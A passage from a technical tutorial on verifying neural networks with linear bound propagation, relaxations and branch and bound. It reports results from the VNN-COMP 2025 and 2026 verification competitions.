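| Linear program for every neuron | −0.75 | −2.2 |
| Exact | 0 | −2 |

The best slopes for the output pass are 0.8 for p and 0 for y3. These make the coefficients of ReLU(y1) cancel, so its slope in that pass has no effect. Its slope in the pass that bounds q has a large effect because it sets l.

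Xu and colleagues plotted the same sequence for a trained network over 200 tuning steps. At first the linear program gave a much tighter bound than the untuned slopes did. The tuned bound soon became tighter than that linear program's, and a new linear program built on the tuned l and u was only slightly tighter than the tuned bound. They report that computing the tuned bounds takes one or two orders of magnitude less time than solving a linear program, because the whole computation runs on a graphics processor.

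The fourth row of the table gives the limit of this approach. A tighter range gives a smaller triangle, which can raise the minimum of a linear program but never lower it. Solving a linear program for every neuron, layer by layer, therefore gives bounds at least as tight as those from any choice of slopes.

Tuning the hidden-layer bounds takes time and may not be worthwhile on easy problems. *Beta-CROWN* reports that on one easily verified model, turning off joint tuning of the hidden and final bounds helped slightly, because looser bounds took less time to compute. α,β-CROWN, which placed first at VNN-COMP 2025, tunes both sets of bounds together, according to its developers in the report by Kaulen and colleagues.

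### How much an exact linear program gains

Salman, Yang and colleagues measured how much room the triangle relaxation leaves for better slopes, in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They compared three ways of bounding the margin:

- **Greedy:** Wong and Kolter's algorithm, with Fast-Lin's slopes, for every layer
- **Last layer:** greedy bounds for the hidden layers and an exact linear program for the output
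- **Full:** an exact linear program for every neuron

A network with 10,000 neurons needs about 100,000 linear programs for ten images. At ten seconds each, these would take around 11 days run one after another, so the experiments used 1,000 machines. They took more than 22 CPU-years in total.

The first experiment computed limits on the robust error, the share of test digits that an attacker can get misclassified. An attack and an exact solver give lower limits. The exact solver, which had an hour per problem, also gives an upper limit, as do the relaxations. These figures are for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons:

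| Training | ε | Attack | Exact solver | Full | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.03 | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| On the dual bound | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| On the dual bound | 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

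In the first row, the full program removes 35% to 40% of the greedy method's excess over the exact answer, which still leaves a large gap. Salman and colleagues conclude that even the best relaxation of this kind cannot give tight answers in the cases they tried.

The last row fits that conclusion less well. There the full program removes about 95% of the excess, and its limit is within a third of a percentage point of the exact error. The paper considers this tightness of little use, partly because the network is poor, with an error of 39% on unchanged images. But the row shows that the triangle relaxation can be nearly exact on a network trained for it.

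The second experiment searched for certified radii on ten images per network. The table gives average ℓ∞ radii for handwritten digits, in thousandths:

| Network | Training | Greedy | Last layer | Full | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hidden layers of 100 | Adversarial | 41.7 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 81.2 |
| 9 hidden layers of 500 | Ordinary | 12.6 | 13.3 | 16.8 | 45.8 |
| 9 hidden layers of 500 | Adversarial | 20.8 | 22.0 | 28.5 | 129.5 |
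| 4 convolutional layers | Ordinary | 6.1 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 43.3 |
| 2 convolutional layers | Dual bound | 153.2 | 160.8 | 160.8 | 226.7 |

Solving only the last layer exactly adds about 5% in every row. Solving every layer adds 33% to 43% on the deeper networks in the middle three rows, so most of the improvement there comes from better hidden-layer bounds. α-CROWN also tightens those bounds, while a single linear program at the output doesn't.

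The 5% figure is rough because the search for the two linear-program radii stopped at a tolerance of 5% of the greedy radius, and many of the reported gains are exactly that size. On one untrained network, the paper reports a smaller radius for the last-layer program than for the greedy method, which an exact search could not produce.

The greedy baseline also uses Fast-Lin's slopes, so the gain over CROWN's slopes would probably be smaller. Even so, α-CROWN can't certify a larger radius than the full program does on these networks. In the table, the full program's radius is smaller than the attack's by a factor of 1.4 to 5, although part of that gap may come from the attack.

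### Why no slope closes the gap

The triangles give the tightest possible convex description of a layer if the verifier has only the layer's box of pre-activation bounds. Salman and colleagues prove that, for a layer in which no two neurons share an input to their activation functions, the separate relaxations together form the convex hull of the layer's graph over the box. A tighter relaxation has to use the fact that some points in the box cannot occur.

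In the example, y1 − y3 = 2x2 + 2, which is never negative on the square, but the box contains the point y1 = −1, y3 = 1. Interval bounds use this point as the worst case and so give −1. The best slope gives a tighter bound because it also uses the dependence on the input, but its lines must still be valid across the whole box.

One way past the triangle is to treat a neuron's weighted sum and its ReLU as a single operation. The triangle bounds the third neuron by

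z3 ≤ 0.25x1 − 0.25x2 + 0.5

which uses x1 and x2 only through y3. Over the square, however, two stronger bounds hold, z3 ≤ (1 + x1)/2 and z3 ≤ (1 − x2)/2. The triangle's bound is just their average. A linear program with both of them gives g ≥ −0.5. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses a tighter relaxation of single neurons in this spirit. It reports that its fast propagation algorithm surpasses the strongest possible algorithm that keeps to the triangle.

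A multi-neuron relaxation adds constraints that link several neurons. Since y1 is never below y3, ReLU(y1) is never below ReLU(y3), and adding the constraint z1 ≥ z3 to the linear program gives the exact bound g ≥ 0. Choosing which neurons to link is hard in a real network, where a layer of 1,000 neurons has about 500,000 pairs.

Semidefinite programming links all the neurons of a layer together. It describes each ReLU by z ≥ 0, z ≥ y and z(z − y) = 0. It then gives every product of two variables its own entry in a matrix and requires only that the matrix have no negative eigenvalues, which is always true of the actual products. The basic form of this relaxation gives a bound of about −0.62 for g.

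| Method | Lower bound on g |
|---|---|
| CROWN, DeepPoly | −1.5 |
| Fast-Lin, DeepZ | −1.25 |
| Intervals | −1 |
| Tuned slopes, triangle linear program | −0.75 |
| Semidefinite program, basic form | −0.62 |
| Linear program with sum and ReLU combined | −0.5 |
| Linear program with the two neurons linked | 0 |
| Exact | 0 |

### Which orderings always hold

The order of that table is not the same for every network, or even for every output of this one. For f, CROWN's bound of −2 is exact, and both Fast-Lin and intervals are looser. For ReLU networks, some comparisons are theorems and others describe what usually happens:

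| Comparison | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle linear program and any slopes, with the same l and u | The program is never looser | The triangle lies between any two valid lines |
| Linear program for every neuron and tuned slopes | The program is never looser | Same argument, layer by layer |
| Multi-neuron constraints added to the triangle | Never looser than the triangle | Extra constraints only shrink the region |
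| CROWN and Fast-Lin | CROWN is usually tighter | g is an exception |
| CROWN and intervals | CROWN is usually tighter | g is an exception |
| Semidefinite and triangle relaxations | Neither always wins | Examples exist both ways |

Zonotopes are as tight as Fast-Lin, as the previous section showed, so the fourth row also covers DeepZ. Salman and colleagues say in passing that interval bounds are looser still than the linear ones, which is usually true in practice but not in general. A slope of 0 for every unstable ReLU never gives looser bounds than intervals, so tuning that starts from these slopes and keeps its best result has the same guarantee.

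The basic semidefinite relaxation can be looser than the triangle relaxation, as a single ReLU neuron shows. Suppose y = 2x + 1 with x in [−1, 1], so that y lies between −1 and 3. At x = 0 the true post-activation value is 1, while the triangle allows values up to 1.5 and the basic semidefinite relaxation allows values up to 1.62. The semidefinite relaxation gains its advantage from the links between neurons, which a single neuron lacks.

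### Affine images for ℓ2 perturbations

The box of pre-activation bounds is especially loose for ℓ2 perturbations. Chiu and colleagues separate two kinds of looseness. Geometric loss arises when the linear bound must hold over a larger set than the pre-activations that can occur. Functional loss arises when the bound is not the best linear bound for the set it must cover. Over a box, some slope always lets α-CROWN reach the exact minimum, so it has no functional loss and all of its loss at a single layer is geometric.

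Their earlier method, SDP-CROWN (2025), shrinks the set by intersecting the box with an axis-aligned ellipsoid. It uses a formula derived by semidefinite programming to compute a linear bound over the ellipsoid, so the backward pass keeps its usual form. But a weight matrix usually tilts an ellipsoid. In the running example, the ℓ2 ball of radius 1 becomes a tilted ellipse in the plane of y1 and y2, because both pre-activations rise with x1. After each axis is scaled to the same length, the axis-aligned ellipse SDP-CROWN would draw around it is about 2.4 times too wide in the tilted ellipse's narrow direction. The factor can be very large for a large matrix with some very small singular values.

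The 2026 method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, adds the tilted set as a constraint. It describes the set as all points Wx + b with x in the previous layer's ellipsoid, and this description is exact for the first layer. It also makes the slope of every linear bound a free variable in the optimization. SDP-CROWN took its slopes from α-CROWN, so shrinking the set sometimes left its bound unchanged.

The tilted set creates a large matrix condition that would take too long to solve exactly. The verifier needs a number σ at least as large as every eigenvalue of a matrix built from W and one multiplier per neuron. SDP-CROWN used the largest multiplier times the squared norm of W. The new method sums the absolute values in each row of the matrix and uses the largest sum, which is also a valid upper limit on the eigenvalues. It can scale the rows to lower this limit. Suppose W has the rows (1, 1) and (1,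 0), as for y1 and y2, and the multipliers are 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second. The largest eigenvalue and the largest row sum are both 2, while SDP-CROWN's rule gives 2.62. In a convolutional layer, most entries of the matrix are zero, and the program skips them.

Chiu and colleagues measured verified accuracy, the share of images that a method certifies, on five networks whose training did not limit how sharply the output can change. The attack column is an upper limit on what any method could certify:

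| Network | ℓ2 radius | Attack | Affine image | SDP-CROWN | α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training | 0.15 | 98% | 69% | 42% | 3% |
| Digits, adversarial training | 0.25 | 98.5% | 90.5% | 33% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 75.5% | 51.5% | 34.5% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (CNN-A-Adv) | 32/255 | 63.5% | 39.5% | 9% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (CNN-A-Adv4) | 32/255 | 53% | 37.5% | 14.5% | 0.5% |

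The method took between 4 and 25 seconds per image, against about 2.4 for α-CROWN. It also certified more images than β-CROWN, which adds branch-and-bound. β-CROWN was given 150 seconds per image and certified at most 29.5% of images on these networks. The 17% to 57.5% improvement over the best earlier methods claimed in the abstract is in percentage points. In these tests the program applied the tilted constraint only to the first layer, so a large gain came from describing that layer's geometry accurately.

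On nine other networks, whose training did limit their sensitivity, the gain over SDP-CROWN was smaller, from 2 to 11.5 points. Both methods used the same propagated ball on those networks, so the gain probably comes from the free slopes. α-CROWN did badly on them too, certifying fewer images on all nine than the crude baseline that multiplies the norms of the weight matrices.

These results provide little evidence about how α-CROWN compares for ℓ∞ perturbations, where its boxes fit the input set best. Chiu and colleagues describe an extension to other norms but report experiments only for ℓ2. In their plots of average margins, all the methods are close together at small radii, and α-CROWN's bound drops fastest as the radius grows. The new method's lead therefore depends partly on the radii in the benchmark.

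## What do today's verifiers use them for?

Current verifiers mostly use linear bounds within a search called branch and bound. If a bound is too loose to prove a property, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases, bounds each one and discards those it can prove. This search makes an otherwise incomplete method complete.

### One split on g

Suppose a user wants to prove that g = ReLU(y1) − ReLU(y3) never falls below zero on the square. The best single slope only gives g ≥ −0.75. The verifier can then split on the sign of y3:

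| Case | What is left of g | Best lower slope for y1 | Lower bound on g |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | ReLU(y1) − ReLU(y3) | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| y3 ≤ 0 | ReLU(y1) | 0 | 0 |
| y3 ≥ 0 | ReLU(y1) − y3 | 1 | 0 |

If y3 ≤ 0, only a ReLU remains, which is never negative, so this half is proven. If y3 ≥ 0, the slope of 1 gives y1 − y3 = 2x2 + 2, which is never negative on the square. The two halves need different slopes for y1, which is why no single slope could prove the property.

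How much a split improves the bound depends on the neuron. If the verifier splits on y1 first and keeps the old l and u for y3, the best bound stays at −0.75 in both halves. Verifiers therefore use heuristics to pick the neuron whose split should help most.

A verifier can also halve the input box. For x1 between −1 and 0, y3 is never positive, which proves that half. In the other half the bound is −2/3. As the verifier keeps halving the piece around the input (0, −1), the bound there rises to −1/2, −1/3 and −1/4. It approaches zero but never reaches it, because y3 stays unstable in that piece. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs. Halving each of 5 inputs once gives 32 boxes, but halving each of the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

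In a ReLU network, splitting neurons always ends because the network is linear once no unstable neurons remain, but in practice the search often runs out of time first. For curved activations, a verifier can split a neuron's range at any point, giving two shorter curves that straight lines fit more closely.

### Why fast bounds suit the search

A search may need to bound thousands of cases, so a slightly looser bound that takes far less time can be the better choice. The backward pass consists of matrix products, so a graphics processor can run it for many cases together. Li and colleagues write that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of sub-domains at once.

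The verifier can also keep the hidden layers' bounds from the original problem and repeat only the final pass. On the 4×[1024] digit classifier, where the hidden layers account for nearly all the multiplications, it could bound more than 900 cases with the multiplications needed to recompute the hidden layers' bounds once. The old bounds remain valid in every case, though they are wider than necessary.

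### Split constraints and cutting planes

A split adds a constraint on the inputs, and a bound that ignores this constraint can be worse than the bound without the split. Take f = ReLU(y1) − ReLU(y2), for which CROWN's slope gave the exact minimum of −2 without any split. In the case y1 ≤ 0, f equals −y2 = −x1 − 2, whose minimum over the whole square is −3. It reaches −3 only at x1 = 1, where y1 is positive, so no input in this case gives −3.

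β-CROWN uses the constraint as Clip-and-Verify does, through a non-negative multiplier, here called β:

f ≥ −y2 + βy1 = (β − 1)x1 + βx2 + β − 2

The minimum over the square is −2 − |β − 1|, which gives −3 at β = 0 and the exact value, −2, at β = 1.

Enforcing the splits adds one step to the backward recursion. After the pass crosses a layer's activation functions, it adds β to the coefficient of each neuron that the case fixes as off and subtracts β from the coefficient of each neuron fixed as on. The pass then carries these terms back through the weights with the rest. Each split neuron has its own β, and gradient ascent tunes the βs together with the slopes α. Once the search has split every unstable neuron, the best βs give the exact minimum for the case, so the method is complete without a linear programming solver.

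GCP-CROWN extends the idea to cutting planes. A cutting plane is a linear inequality that holds for the real network but rules out part of the relaxation. An example is z3 ≤ z1, the constraint that made the linear program for g exact. For any μ ≥ 0, adding μ(z3 − z1) gives

g ≥ (1 − μ)(z1 − z3)

At μ = 1, the right-hand side is 0, so the pass proves the property without any split. BICCOS gets its cutting planes from the search. Once the verifier has proven the property for the case in which y1 is off and y3 is on, no violating input can have that combination. If s is 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off, this means s3 ≤ s1. The verifier can then use this inequality in other branches.

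α,β-CROWN uses all three methods, according to its developers' description in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). On smaller networks it can also pass tuned bounds to a mixed integer programming solver, which handles the on-off choices exactly.

### The competition in 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP runs every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

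In 2025, seven tools competed on 16 benchmarks in the regular track, and in 2026, thirteen tools competed on 24. The regular-track scores for tools that use linear bounds and their main rivals were:

| Tool | Main technique | 2025 score (at most 1,600) | 2026 score (at most 2,400) | Wrong answers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 | 1 |
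| Vibecheck | Linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, branch and bound | – | 2,278.6 | 0 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | Linear bounds in a search modelled on SAT solvers | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 | 94 |
| NNV | Star sets | 796.4 | 1,149.5 | 0 |
| CORA | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 987.2 | 1,055.5 | 1 |
| Bright | Linear bounds, branch and bound | – | 1,000.5 | 0 |
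| SuperSimple | Linear bounds, no branching | – | 665.3 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT share the auto_LiRPA library, as *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* points out. The reports for both years conclude that the best tools combine linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound. α,β-CROWN also won the extended track in 2026, with the maximum of 600 points against 574 for Vibecheck and 478 for PyRAT.

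Vibecheck came a surprising second, scoring within 3% of the winner. Its two developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, which suggests that the published methods are now understood well enough for a newcomer to reproduce them quickly, although one of the developers also built nnenum, an older competitor.

The teams propose many of the benchmarks themselves and may tune their tools to them. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026. That doesn't seem to explain its win, because it got the full 100 points on each of the other 17 and lost points only on three of its own.

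### What is in reach

In the 2026 regular track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, about 94%. The results varied widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Network | Allowed inputs | Time per problem | Proven | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 300 neurons | Ranges of 5 flight variables | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence safety (safeNLP) | 128 hidden neurons | Boxes around reworded sentences | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
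| Indoor objects (MetaRoom) | 0.5 to 7.4 million parameters | Camera moves of around 0.01 mm | about 3.5 min | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small vision Transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | ε = 1/255 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Certifiably trained image classifiers | Seven-layer convolutional | ε = 1/255 to 8/255 | about 6 min | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million parameters | Changes to one or more pixels, up to all | about 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |
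| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million mostly binary weights | ε = 1 to 15, apparently on a 0–255 scale | 8 min | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGG-16, a large image classifier, but left 77 properties unresolved on Transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Changing a few pixels probably leaves most of VGG-16's neurons stable, while a Transformer multiplies varying quantities together. The Transformer benchmark is also deliberately hard, because its proposers removed images that a plain CROWN-like method could certify.

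The perturbations are still small. The MetaRoom networks have millions of parameters, but the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. No tool proved any of the 45 properties of the traffic-sign networks. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of them, so at most nine could be true.

Verification can be slow even on networks trained for it. For the benchmark of certifiably trained classifiers, its proposer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 test problems from six such networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, and 2,994 timed out. On the hardest network, 14% timed out. A seven-layer CIFAR-10 classifier reached a certified accuracy of 66% at ε = 2/255 and 35% at ε = 8/255. The benchmark deliberately includes 18 problems that had timed out.

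### How much the search adds

SuperSimple gives a rough measure of how much linear bounds can prove alone. It looks for counterexamples with an attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN from auto_LiRPA, and stops there. It proved 544 properties in the regular track, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982.

| Benchmark | Proven by SuperSimple | Proven by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classification | 120 | 121 |
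| Realistic image shifts | 53 | 64 |
| ACAS Xu | 54 | 139 |
| safeNLP | 161 | 418 |
| ReLUSplitter | 28 | 96 |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 0 | 127 |

The search added almost nothing on malware classification. It was essential on CIFAR-100, but the proposers had removed the images that plain CROWN could verify. SuperSimple also ran on a machine without a GPU, so some of its failures may be timeouts.

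The ReLUSplitter benchmark rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. This loosens the linear bounds without changing the true answer. α,β-CROWN solved all 120 of these problems and SuperSimple solved 52, including problems solved by finding a counterexample.

### Proving that a controller is stable

Verifiers can also check properties outside classification. Li and colleagues show how to use α,β-CROWN for control systems, in which a neural network chooses an action from the current state. Engineers often want to prove that such a system returns to a resting state, for example that a drone returns to hovering in place.

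The standard tool for proving that a system settles at its resting state is a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at that state and positive everywhere else. The system settles there if V(x′) < V(x) for every other state x in a suitable region, where x′ is the state after x. The verifier computes an upper bound on V(x′) − V(x) over a box of states and splits the box if the bound is not negative.

Bounding V(x′) − V(x) in a single graph can give a tighter result than bounding each term separately. For example, let x′ = x/2 and V(x) = |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between 0.5 and 1. Bounded separately, V(x′) lies in [0.25, 0.5] and V(x) in [0.5, 1], so the difference could be zero and the proof that V decreases fails. A backward pass through the single graph expresses both terms in the same x. Every ReLU is stable on this range, so the difference is −x/2, which is at most −0.25.

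At the resting state itself the difference is exactly zero, so no strict inequality can hold there. The tutorial's example therefore allows a tolerance. It has two state variables between −2 and 2 and asks for

V(x′) − V(x) + 0.1·V(x) < 10⁻⁶

This makes V shrink by about 10% per step until it reaches roughly 10⁻⁵, as long as the state stays in the box. It doesn't prove that the system reaches the resting state exactly. A full proof also has to show that the state cannot leave the region, so such proofs usually cover a set of states where V is below some threshold.

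Li and colleagues note that general solvers for nonlinear constraints often scale poorly on these problems, partly because they make little use of graphics processors. The competition includes one such benchmark, in which a small network models a quadrotor in two dimensions with six state variables. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 problems in about half a minute or less each, while PyRAT solved 8 and NNV solved 9. In Kaulen and colleagues' report on the 2025 competition, the α,β-CROWN team says its Clip-and-Verify method cut the running time for Lyapunov functions by more than half.

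The tutorial also covers two related uses. One is to bound the next state directly and repeat this at each step to enclose every state the system can reach. The other is planning, where the verifier computes a lower bound on the total cost of a sequence of actions. The gap between that bound and the cost of the best plan found so far limits how much a better plan could lower the cost.

### Wrong answers

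A claimed proof is much harder to check than a counterexample, because the tool usually answers with a single word. The competition's organisers often don't know the true answer, so they detect a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

SobolBox samples inputs and reports a property as proven if none of them violates it, a method its developer describes as unsound. On one 2026 benchmark about aircraft taxiing, it reported the same 59 proofs as α,β-CROWN and earned full points. In 2025 it reported 1,122 proofs and got 55 answers wrong.

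The result of a tool called ACT on the 2026 Transformer benchmark is open to similar doubt. ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. On other benchmarks, ACT gave 10 wrong answers and proved only 35 properties of the CIFAR-100 networks. Its Transformer result may be correct, but the benchmark was unlikely to expose a false proof, because its proposers had removed the images for which they found adversarial examples. Excluding ACT's result would leave the top four places unchanged.

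Two benchmarks address this problem. One encodes 3-SAT formulas with known answers as networks, much as the proof that verification is NP-complete does. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright solved all 100 of its problems. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the other, SoundnessBench, which hides counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. α,β-CROWN solved 59 of its 60 problems and answered one incorrectly. We can't tell from the published count whether that error was a false proof or an invalid counterexample.

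The same uncertainty applies to NeuralSAT's 94 errors, 86 of them on safeNLP. Without the penalties, it would have placed third in 2026. Agate, a new tool, had the most errors, 955. Its developer blames a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples, so those errors are weak evidence about whether its proofs are correct.

Rounding causes subtler disagreements. In 2025 the organisers found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, so they scored the results both with and without a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. More counterexamples counted as valid with the tolerance, so more claimed proofs were scored as wrong. Wrong answers rose from 2 to 20 for CORA, from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT and from 0 to 19 for NNV. α,β-CROWN had none in either case.

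Ladner and colleagues describe a compromise for 2026, in which a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly but its output may miss by up to 10⁻⁴. A counterexample that needs this tolerance still earns points but can't overturn another tool's proof. The organisers acknowledge that their reference run also uses finite precision, so borderline cases depend on the software and hardware. In the longer term, they want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.
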